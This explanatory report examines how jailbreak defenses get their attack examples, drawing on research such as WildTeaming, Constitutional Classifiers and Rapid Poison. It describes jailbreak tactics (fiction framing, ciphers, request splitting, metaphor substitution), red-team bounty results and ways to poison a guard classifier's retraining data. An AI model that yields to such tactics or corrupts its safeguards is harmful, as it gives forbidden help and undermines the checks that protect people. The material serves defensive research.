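# Can jailbreak defenses keep pace without retaining real user attack data?

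## Where jailbreak defenses get their attack examples

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its safety rules forbid. Defenses against jailbreaks learn largely from examples of earlier attacks, and the obvious source is the record of what users typed. That record also contains patients' notes, source code and unsigned contracts, so many business customers want their provider to keep none of it, but deleting every conversation also removes the record of any attacks that succeeded.

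Providers disagree about how much that loss matters. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it began requiring all traffic on its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, partly to defend against new jailbreaks. That August, OpenAI announced in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would look for misuse without giving its staff access to customers' text.

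### What attack examples do inside a defense

A typical jailbreak has two parts, which *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploit and the payload. The exploit is the wording that gets a model past its safety rules, and the payload is the forbidden request it carries. The exploit might be a role-play, a translation into a rare language, a string of odd characters that an algorithm found by trial and error, or a way of splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. Defenders worry most about universal jailbreaks, exploits that work with a wide range of payloads, because one person can find one and thousands can copy it.

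Developers can defend a model against jailbreaks with safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, or with a guard classifier that runs beside it. The classifier is a model that reads prompts, responses or internal activations (the numbers the main model computes on the way to its answer) and flags or blocks harmful exchanges. Retraining a frontier model is slow and expensive, so safety training in a deployed model often lags the latest jailbreaks by months, as Piet and colleagues point out. Providers can replace a classifier far more often, so how fast a defense adapts depends mostly on how fast its classifiers can change.

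Both kinds of defense use attack examples for training and testing. In safety training, developers train the model on disguised harmful requests paired with the refusals it should give. They train a classifier on exchanges labeled harmful or harmless. Testing requires attacks that were not in the training data, because a good score on familiar attacks may only show that the defense has memorized them.

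Classifiers also need data to set their thresholds. A classifier gives each exchange a score, and the provider chooses the score above which the system blocks. The usual method is to score a collection of harmless prompts and set the threshold so that the system blocks only the share of them that the provider will tolerate as false alarms. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a tolerance of 1%, the provider puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Attack examples can also be used to set a threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense at Anthropic in which a lightweight classifier screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. In one version, the researchers set the lightweight classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in the company's own collection.

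In at least one design, the choice of examples can determine whether a jailbreak defense detects an attack at all, but adding the right examples can also reduce detection of other attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied a detector that judges a prompt by where it falls among 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with examples from a single attack family, which appends an algorithm-generated suffix to the request, and reset the threshold to target a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. On Llama-3-8B, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families tested fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On a Mistral model, the same swap reduced detection of the suffix family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%.

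### Who writes the attacks

Providers' logs contain in-the-wild attacks, which are jailbreak attempts that ordinary users of a deployed system make without being asked to. These are the attacks a defense exists to stop, and they include the copied prompts, small changes and misspellings found in real use. Providers can collect them only after the product is exposed to attackers, and the attacks are mixed in with other users' private conversations.

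Developers can generate synthetic attacks in bulk with a language model or an algorithm, without customer text and even before they have customers. Other attacks come from people who knowingly help or at least choose to share them. In red-teaming, people or automated tools attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and companies often pay bounties for results. Hobbyists also publish jailbreaks independently. JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, let users upload jailbreaks and vote on which ones worked.

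Working defenses tend to mix these sources. Cunningham and colleagues trained their classifiers on synthetic data generated from written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real people's chatbot conversations. Human red-teamers then spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the defenses. Finally, the team ran the finished system on Anthropic's live traffic without letting it block anyone, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges.

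None of the training attacks the team describes came from real users, but its account does include real users' text twice, both times mainly as a sample of harmless use. Curated harmless prompts are a poor substitute. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds they had set for a 5% false-alarm rate on tidy, purpose-written instructions gave one detector a rate of between 11.6% and 27.2% on real users' prompts. A provider might manage without real attack data and still need some real traffic to know how often it is blocking innocent people.

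### Four acts that "using user data" runs together

A provider can scan a request as it passes through, store it, let staff read it, or train a model on it. It can do some of these without the others, as an invented conversation shows, but arguments about privacy often treat them as one thing.

An employee at an insurance firm asks the firm's AI assistant, which runs on a rented model, for help getting into a colleague's email account. The model refuses. The employee rewords the request eleven times, and the last version, written as dialogue for a thriller, gets a usable answer.

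If the provider only scans, a guard classifier scores each message and reply in memory, and the text is gone once the answer has been delivered. The last exchange scores just under the threshold, so nobody at the provider ever learns of the attack. If the provider also stores the conversation for 30 days, a program can analyze all twelve messages together and detect that someone keeps trying to get past the same refusal, without any employee opening the conversation. Reading starts when a reviewer opens it, perhaps after an alert, and sees what the thriller framing did. Training starts when an engineer adds the twelfth message to the classifier's training set. Training needs the text for a while, but it doesn't strictly need a person to read it. Piet and colleagues built a detector that labels new prompts itself and retrains on its own labels.

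AI companies set separate rules for storing, reviewing, training on and scanning customer data. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of business customers' API traffic (requests sent through its programming interface) for up to 30 days to monitor abuse, and does not train on the traffic unless the customer opts in. Under one arrangement, it stores encrypted content but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. Under another, staff may read whatever its classifiers flag. Anthropic offers some customers a temporary exemption from storage, according to *Covered Models*, its policy page for its most capable models. The exemption affects only the retention and review of stored data, and real-time classifiers still scan everything.

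Retention here means storing prompts and responses after the system has answered the request. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not store a customer's prompts or responses after processing, with stated exceptions. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, even under ZDR the company may keep data where the law requires it, and may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat or session. OpenAI also retains images that its scanners flag as possible child sexual abuse material.

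Anthropic's exception for flagged sessions is awkward for defenders because it preserves only the attacks that the classifiers notice. The insurance employee's whole session might still be saved, including the successful attempt, because any of the eleven failed attempts could trigger the classifier. But if someone with a polished exploit succeeds on the first message, defenders have no record of the attack.

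Zero data retention (ZDR) covers only part of a provider's traffic. Anthropic stores consumer chats and does not offer ZDR on consumer plans, and OpenAI's version excludes Free, Plus, Go and Pro users, as Axios noted in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). A company with both consumer and business customers can therefore use attacks on its consumer products to improve defenses for all of them. But attackers also use business accounts. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials.

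A provider's promise not to train on user data may also cover only some of its models. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* ruled out training on users' chats except those flagged for safety review, which the company could use to train models for its trust and safety team. For the data it began storing in June 2026, Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on it or use it for anything unrelated to safety. Read literally, that promise would allow training a guard classifier, but the company's current API documentation rules out training any model on retained data without the customer's express permission.

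### The numbers that describe a defense

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the forbidden help. Published figures are hard to compare because researchers count attempts differently. If a request works with probability p on one try, it works at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a request with a 1% chance of working on each try has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat without disguising them, 50 times each and with the randomness of the model's answers set high, and got a success rate of 83%. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same requests and model with one try each, though with a different judge.

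The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as forbidden help, also makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both truly fail half the time and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. One system scores 60% and the other 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of tries and the judge used.

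False-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a defense wrongly flags or blocks. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day would block ten thousand of them. The rate also depends on who is asking. The first version of Anthropic's classifier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one standard exam set and 26.05% in a harder one, so a defense with a low average rate could still be unusable for chemists.

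The distribution gap is the difference between the attacks a defense was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Researchers can simulate this gap by withholding some attacks during development. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), for example, sets its alarm threshold using only known sources of attacks and withholds every example from one other source until the final test. Coverage is the share of attacks met in use that belong to kinds represented in the training data. If a service meets 1,000 attacks in a month and 900 are of kinds its classifier trained on, coverage is 90%, though the classifier may still miss some of those 900.

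### A test for keeping pace

A defense keeps pace if it blocks a new attack within a set time of the attack's first use, at an acceptable false-positive rate. Both limits are needed to make this testable, because a defense could otherwise pass by blocking everything or by taking any amount of time to respond.

Jailbreak detectors need updates to keep up with new attacks. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of attacks from 2023 and did not retrain it. Over the next nine months, the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. When they retrained weekly on the detector's own labels, misses fell from 4% to 0.3%. They held the false-positive rate at 0.1%, so the two miss rates can be compared fairly.

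The date a jailbreak first came into use is hard to establish. Piet and colleagues thought the most accurate test would use providers' own traffic, but they ruled it out because of privacy restrictions and dated many of their attacks from archived snapshots of JailbreakChat. A provider that stores no traffic has the same problem with its own product. It may learn of an exploit from a researcher or a forum and be unable to tell whether customers had been using it for a day or for six months.

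Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and reported it. On June 12, 2026, the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to suspend the model. By June 30, 18 days later, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had learned of the attack from outside researchers, not from its own logs. The model was offline during those 18 days, so the delay exposed nobody to the attack. Anthropic also conceded that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, but it didn't say how much more often, so the increase in false positives can't be assessed.

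## Training on attacks logged from real users

A provider that stores its traffic still has to find the attacks in it and turn them into training data. Suppose the insurance firm's provider kept the conversation in which an employee got help with a colleague's email account by asking for thriller dialogue. The provider searches a large sample of traffic for suspicious sessions and selects this one because the model refused repeatedly. A reviewer or another model labels the early messages as failed attempts and the last one as a successful jailbreak. If other users pasted in the same text, the provider removes the duplicates so that one popular prompt doesn't dominate the training data.

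The provider can then turn one logged attack into many training examples. A person or a language model identifies the tactic, here presenting a forbidden request as fiction. A language model then writes variants that apply the tactic to other forbidden requests, along with harmless requests for thriller dialogue that the defense must learn to allow. Engineers train the defense on these examples and test it, ideally on tactics left out of training.

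### Finding rare examples in ordinary traffic

Harmful requests are so rare in ordinary traffic that labelers who read a random sample waste most of their time. OpenAI faced this problem when it built a classifier for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. The classifier looked for harmful content rather than jailbreaks, but much of the method carries over. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that 0.04% of the sampled user prompts involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. On average, 10,000 random prompts would include four that involve self-harm and about two that involve hateful threats.

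The team used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose what people label next. They drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each item with their latest classifier. They chose some items for labeling at random, so that the batch still reflected real traffic. They added items that scored above a threshold and were probably harmful, and items with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

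Markov and colleagues compared active learning with random selection by running three rounds of training with each, starting from 6,000 labeled public examples. In each round they scored 500,000 production samples and picked about 2,000 to label. Labelers found undesired content in about 40% of the samples chosen through active learning and 3.4% of those chosen at random. For self-harm, the shares were 1.85% and 0.09%, or about 37 examples per batch instead of two.

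Active learning is bad at finding good jailbreaks because the classifier scores them as harmless rather than uncertain. Only the random part of the batch can include them. Even if all 2,000 items were random, a jailbreak that appears once in 100,000 requests would turn up in about one batch in fifty.

The 2022 paper also reports how much real traffic improves a classifier. The researchers trained one on about 90,000 public examples, then added 69,000 synthetic ones, then 60,000 labeled samples of production traffic. They tested each version on production traffic and scored it from 0 to 1, where a high score means it finds most harmful items with few false alarms. On self-harm, the score rose from 0.063 with public data alone to 0.086 with the synthetic examples and 0.621 with the production samples. On hateful content, it rose from 0.417 to 0.551 to 0.843.

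That comparison is somewhat unfair to synthetic data. The team had written much of its synthetic data from templates to fix particular biases, and never tested the effect of another 60,000 good synthetic examples. When they added twice as much noisy synthetic text as they had labeled data, performance got worse. But today's models for writing synthetic text are far better than the GPT-3 model the team had.

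Unlabeled real traffic provided some of the benefit of labeled traffic. The researchers used 100,000 unlabeled production samples to train the classifier to represent public and production text in similar ways. This raised the self-harm score of the version trained on public data from 0.063 to 0.281. The technique added almost nothing when the training data already included labeled production samples.

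Labelers also make mistakes, which overall accuracy barely reflects when nearly everything is harmless. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately, checking ten items that labelers had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier rated as probably undesired. They also split the training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. They flagged items where the model's prediction differed from the label, and if more than 30% of an audited sample of these were mislabeled, they relabeled all the flagged items.

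Researchers have since used the same approach on attacks. For *Gandalf the Red* (2025), they sorted a log of more than 270,000 attack prompts into categories, some of them rare. A person repeatedly labeled the prompt for which a simple classifier's prediction was least confident, and 100 to 200 labels per category were enough. When a category was too rare for random sampling to find a first example, the researchers searched for prompts similar to a text they had chosen, which works only for tactics somebody has already thought of.

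### Two public logs

AI companies rarely publish their logs, so much of the open research on attacks by real users draws on two collections from free chatbot sites. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from about 210,000 IP addresses between April and August 2023. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) had just over a million conversations by May 2024, collected from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their chats.

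Most of the harmful material in both logs is sexual. OpenAI's moderation tool, the public version of the classifier that Markov's team built, flagged 54,427 of the LMSYS conversations, including 33,968 for sexual content and 863 for self-harm. In WildChat, 88.5% of the user messages it flagged were sexual.

The logs also contain many copied prompts. Zhao and colleagues searched for seven jailbreak prompts that were circulating online and found them 9,845 times in total. The one with the most users, called Do Anything Now, appeared 2,337 times from 531 users but worked only 16% of the time. Another appeared 274 times and worked 71% of the time. A defender who trained on the raw log would have thousands of near-identical examples, and the common ones would not necessarily be the dangerous ones.

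### WildTeaming: real tactics, generated text

The best-known attempt to turn these logs into defense data is *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang et al., 2024). Jiang and colleagues started with every single-turn conversation in the two logs in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response. To remove requests that involved no real trickery, they sent the prompts to a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that still produced a harmful answer.

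The researchers read roughly 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics. They then gave GPT-4 each of the remaining prompts and asked it to separate the underlying request from the tactics around it, naming and defining any new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances of tactics. Many were the same tactic under different names, so the team grouped them by the similarity of their definitions into 5,688 clusters. Tactics include wrapping a harmful request in humor and putting a content warning in front of it. The number of clusters depends on how GPT-4 worded the definitions and how similar two definitions had to be to be grouped together, so it is only a rough count of distinct tactics.

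To write new attacks, WildTeaming took a plainly worded harmful request, picked a handful of tactics at random and had a language model rewrite the request using them. Two filters discarded results that had drifted off topic or become harmless. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming found at least one working attack for 79.9% of requests, about the same as the 78.6% for PAIR, a method in which a language model keeps revising its own attack. But the variety of tactics helped WildTeaming find different attacks, while PAIR tended to find the same one again. When the goal was to find between one and five distinct attacks within 30 tries, WildTeaming's success rate averaged 60.1% and PAIR's 44.9%.

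The team then used WildTeaming to build WildJailbreak, a public training set of about 262,000 prompts with responses. It has four parts:

- 50,050 direct harmful requests, with refusals
- 50,050 direct harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about eliminating bacteria from raw sushi, with helpful answers
- 82,728 harmful requests disguised with two to seven of the logged tactics, with refusals
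- 78,706 harmless requests disguised in the same way, with helpful answers

WildJailbreak therefore combines tactics from real users with text written by models. GPT-4 wrote the underlying requests, GPT-4 and another model called Mixtral disguised them, and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. The team needed real conversations to find the tactics, but developers who train on WildJailbreak don't handle any real users' messages.

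### Which parts of the data mattered

Jiang and colleagues tested WildJailbreak by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 300,000 general examples plus up to 200,000 from the dataset. They then removed parts of the safety data to see what each part contributed.

| Safety data added | Disguised harmful requests that succeeded | Direct harmful requests that succeeded | Disguised harmless requests refused |
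|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 59.1% | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 5.7% | 54.4% |
| Direct requests only | 57.5% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| Disguised requests only | 2.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% |

When trained without the harmless look-alikes, the model refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, including more than half of the harmless prompts. Training only on direct requests gave little protection against disguised ones, and the model was weaker against direct requests when it trained only on disguised ones. Training on 2,000 safety examples helped noticeably, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, to respond appropriately more than 95% of the time.

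The 1.7% figure makes the defense look stronger than it is, because the test attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks. On a separate set of human-written Do Anything Now jailbreaks, attack success fell from 66% to 14%. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their generated prompts do not fully resemble what real users write.

None of these experiments shows how much the logs contributed. That would have required training on a second dataset of the same size, with tactics invented by a language model. Training on older public safety data instead of WildJailbreak left attack success on the disguised requests at 67.7%, but the older data also differed in the quality of its responses and in how it handled harmless prompts.

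A companion project measured more directly what real text adds. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard classifier on 86,759 examples, most of them synthetic and many disguised by WildTeaming. Only 1,888, about 2%, were actual prompts from the two chat logs. When the team left those out, the classifier's F1 score on ToxicChat, a test made of real users' prompts, fell by 10.3 points out of 100. F1 combines how many harmful prompts a classifier catches with how often its alarms are correct.

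Leaving out the real prompts lowered the score on the team's own mostly synthetic test only slightly, from 88.9 to 88.7. Removing the synthetic disguised prompts lowered the score by 8.4 points on the disguised part of that test, but by only 1.5 on average across public tests. So each kind of data helped most on tests that resembled it. A small amount of real text seems to help a lot, though ToxicChat measures harmful content generally, and the results might differ on a jailbreak-only test.

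WildGuard also cut attack success from 79.8% to 2.4% when used as a filter around a model with little resistance to jailbreaks, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0% to 0.4%. The test prompts again came from WildJailbreak.

### How developers use the dataset now

In November 2024, *Tulu 3*, a report on an open family of models, already described WildJailbreak and WildGuard's data as popular for training. Developers also use WildJailbreak's held-out prompts as a standard safety test, as in *Olmo 3* (2025).

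Alibaba's Qwen team used its harmful prompts for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and a reward steers it toward better ones. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), they first rewarded a small model only for safe answers, and it learned to refuse 96.6% of the time. When they also rewarded helpfulness and penalized refusals, the share of safe answers rose from 64.7% before training to 98.1%, and refusals fell from 12.9% to 5.3%. WildGuard was the judge for those figures, so the training prompts, the test prompts and the judge all derive partly from the same mined tactics. With a large Qwen model as the judge, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 86.5%.

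Later experiments support training on harmless prompts that resemble attacks, although this also let more attacks succeed. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared training on hard attacks alone with training on an equal mix of attacks and disguised harmless prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the mix reduced the refusal rate for harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks from 74–84% to 30–51%, but raised attack success on WildJailbreak by 3.0 to 4.8 percentage points.

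Researchers were still using WildJailbreak in late 2026. *ReSI* (October 2026) takes its safety-training requests from the dataset, and *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (November 2026) trains and tests a detector on it. But the underlying conversations date from May 2024 at the latest, so the dataset lacks any tactic that users invented after that, unless a model also generated it. A detector that scores well on this data has shown that it can handle tactics from 2023 and early 2024.

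### Where logs fall short

A log may contain every attack on a product, but defenders learn only from the ones they notice. WildTeaming started from what a single moderation tool, OpenAI's, had flagged, and that tool missed a lot. Zhao and colleagues ran it and a second classifier on WildChat. At least one of the two flagged 10.46% of user messages, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic. OpenAI's tool alone would have missed about 40% of the messages flagged by either tool.

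WildTeaming's other filters also removed attacks. It used only single-turn conversations, which excluded attacks that build up over several messages, although about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one turn. It also kept only prompts that worked on one fairly weak model, which excluded any that worked only by exploiting a quirk of a stronger model.

Training on attacks a defender has noticed can still help it find some of those it missed. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on LMSYS messages that OpenAI's tool had flagged, with explanations from GPT-4. They tested it on 110 messages that an earlier version of the tool had let through, most of them harmful. Its F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.35 for the same model without the training and 0.71 for GPT-4. However, the researchers found those 110 messages by reading conversations, so a provider that bars its staff from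 doing that would have no such test.

A log also reflects who uses the product it came from. WildChat's visitors didn't need an account, and in a sample of its English conversations, 62% asked for creative writing or similar help and 7% for coding. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, coding and software were the largest topic, and some groups of near-identical prompts probably came from scripts. WildTeaming found 2,526 clusters of tactics in the LMSYS log and 3,903 in WildChat, but 5,688 when it combined them, so only about 740 overlapped. The clustering method may explain some of the difference, but the small overlap suggests that a third product's log would contain many tactics missing from both. Attackers would also have different goals when targeting an insurance firm's assistant that can read files and send email than when using a free chatbot site.

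The most serious misuse is the hardest to find in these logs. In 2023, OpenAI's moderation tool sorted harmful text into five broad categories: sexual content, harassment, violence, hate and self-harm. It had no category for hacking or biological weapons, so a calm, technical request for help with either could pass unflagged, and WildTeaming would have missed it.

Defenders can partly get around this by reusing an attack tactic with a different request. A trick that someone used to get erotica can go into a training example about weapons, and WildTeaming makes this kind of swap. But someone seeking help with a weapon might spend weeks on an elaborate attack, which a person who wants erotica has little reason to do. Defenders can't extract a tactic from a log in which nobody has used it.

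Attackers can also plant misleading examples in the data. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, studied this kind of attack on Rapid Response, a method that uses a language model to write variants of each newly caught jailbreak and retrains a guard classifier on them. Anthropic uses the method in its safeguards, according to the paper. In the experiment, an attacker who contributed 18 of roughly 900 caught jailbreaks could corrupt about 1% of the classifier's training data.

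Depending on the attacker's aim, this was enough to make the retrained classifier block up to 100% of harmless prompts of a chosen kind, or miss up to 96% of harmful requests that carried a signal the attacker had selected. When the attacker targeted single academic subjects, false positives averaged 77.8% on the targeted subjects and 4.7% on the others, so a provider that checked only its overall false-positive rate might not notice the problem.

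The problem extends to other kinds of user data. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (*LLM Hypnosis*, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could make lasting changes to a model that trains on user feedback. They got models to learn invented facts and favor insecure code.

Defenders can screen caught jailbreaks before they enter the training pipeline. Huang and colleagues had a language model do this, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. They also wrote the variants with a model trained to ignore planted instructions, which cut false positives from 98% to 0% in the one case they tested, an attack on legal questions. But the researchers used fixed, hand-written attacks, and they expect attackers who adapt to these defenses to get past them more often.

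## Training on attacks generated by models

A developer without logs can have a language model write the attacks. Outsiders have fewer chances to plant poisoned examples in generated text. The developer can also produce thousands of attacks on a subject that hardly any user has raised, such as chemical weapons. But the developer can't know in advance whether the generated attacks resemble the ones people will try.

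### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic's January 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* describes one way to train a classifier on attacks generated by models. The process starts with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the content the classifier should block or allow. The chemical-weapons constitution forbids help with acquiring, producing or dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals. It allows high-school chemistry, cooking and questions about medicines. It also lists phishing and bomb-making as allowed, because this classifier is meant to catch only chemical-weapons content.

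The researchers then had a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse, write requests in every category. It also wrote harmful and harmless responses to each request. Even helpful-only models sometimes refuse, and refusals in the training data make the classifier worse, so another model filtered them out.

The next step, augmentation, turns each plain example into many disguised ones. The team translated the text, paraphrased it, varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and applied known types of jailbreak, alone and in combination. For example, a plain request might become a role-play in Portuguese. Classifiers generally caught more attacks as the researchers used more kinds of disguise, more training data or a larger underlying model.

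For a prototype, the team also described known jailbreak techniques to a model and asked it to invent new attacks, including long ones spanning several messages. They left this data out of a later version because the accompanying, supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories, which made the labels unreliable.

Finally, the researchers trained two classifiers on the generated examples, mixed with harmless text from contractors instead of users. One classifier reads the request. The other reads the response as the model writes it and estimates, after every word or piece of a word, how likely the full response is to be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the response stops. The researchers also trained the request classifier to block attempts to set up a code with the model, because the response classifier can't interpret a coded answer without seeing the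 request.

Including examples generated from the allowed list improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%, even though the training data already contained the contractors' harmless text. The classifier probably learned to give innocent chemistry questions lower scores, which let the team lower the blocking threshold without causing more false alarms.

To test the system automatically, the researchers combined published jailbreaks, techniques from their own red-teaming and text transformations into about 10,000 attacks on ten forbidden questions. They kept some techniques out of the training data. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

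### What human attackers found

Anthropic had already tested the prototype against human attackers through a bug bounty. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours looking for one jailbreak that would work on ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give. At full detail, the best participant got six. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for use in a product.

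Many of the best-scoring attempts exploited the grading rather than the classifiers. Some participants reworded a question until it was nearly innocent, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. When the researchers replayed a sample of the participants' prompts, only about 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training, compared with about 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both classifiers.

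In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude for a week. According to its *Constitutional Classifiers* announcement, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours trying to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh day, four participants had answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

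The successful methods included ciphers, role-play and swapping dangerous words for innocent ones. All were familiar kinds of attack, and Anthropic had specifically trained the request classifier to block coded communication. Participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Still, the 4.4% from the automated test was an average over thousands of generated attacks, while an attacker needs only one that works and can keep trying until they find it.

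### The 2026 system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reported in January 2026 that further testing had exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Some attackers scattered pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material and had the model reassemble them, so the request classifier did not detect the request. Others had the model answer in metaphors or substitute terms that looked harmless when the response was classified on its own. These attacks make the model less capable, by widely varying amounts. On a graduate-level science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

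Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the request. The exchange classifier improved detection but used 50% more compute, so they put a lightweight screening classifier in front of it.

In the final system, the lightweight classifier is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the main model already computes, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores to decide whether to block.

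The team red-teamed each design and counted high-risk breaches. A breach was high-risk if a single attack got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk breaches | Breaches per 100,000 queries | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
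| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours red-teaming the final system. They found no universal jailbreak and only one high-risk breach, which took 30 hours to find. That is a good result, but one breach is too few to show that the final design is the hardest to break. If it had the same breach rate as the design above it in the table, testers would still find one breach or none about half the time. The team also changed the prizes, half of the questions and the model under attack between tests.

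The older bounty results may also understate what a determined attacker could do. Experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the design with two classifiers in sequence, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The clearest improvement is in the amount of computation required. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their rebuilt version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic. Relative to that rebuilt version, refusals fell by about a third, while computation fell by more than 96%.

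Although the training data was synthetic, Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying solely on synthetic benchmarks can overfit a defense to a limited set of test cases, and they also recommend regular human red-teaming. Some of their own tests used about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work had never been used to train classifiers. This restriction suggests that other red-teamers' attacks did go into training, so the system may not have learned from synthetic attacks alone. The researchers also suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

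### Training a model to attack

A fixed collection of test attacks becomes less informative as developers tune their defense against it. Automated red-teaming can supply new attacks. According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), Perez and colleagues pioneered a version in 2022 that uses reinforcement learning. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a third model scores how harmful the response is, with the score serving as the attacker's reward.

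An attacker trained this way tends to find one trick and repeat it. Asking a model for a variety of attacks produces varied attacks, but they rarely work. In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried to get both variety and success by splitting the job in two.

First, a language model produced thousands of different goals for the attacker, each with its own yes-or-no test of success. For jailbreaks, it derived the goals from a public dataset of prompts by human red-teamers. The researchers then trained an attacker to pursue these goals, with a reward that multiplies several scores:

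reward = success × similarity to an example × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

Because the scores are multiplied, the attacker can't make up for a very low one by doing well on the others. The similarity score applies only to the first attack on each goal and keeps it close to a sample prompt for that goal. The attacker then makes several more attempts at the same goal, each with a difference score of 1 minus its similarity to the closest earlier attempt. The researchers removed the part of the similarity measure that reflects the subject of the attack, so the attacker would have to change its style or tactics. They rewarded brevity because the attacker could otherwise look original by adding irrelevant text, and because real people are more likely to find short attacks by chance.

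The team tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. Attacks from a model that was prompted without further training succeeded only 1% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.24. Reinforcement learning in the style of the 2022 work succeeded 96% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.02. The new method succeeded 79% of the time, with a diversity score of 0.14.

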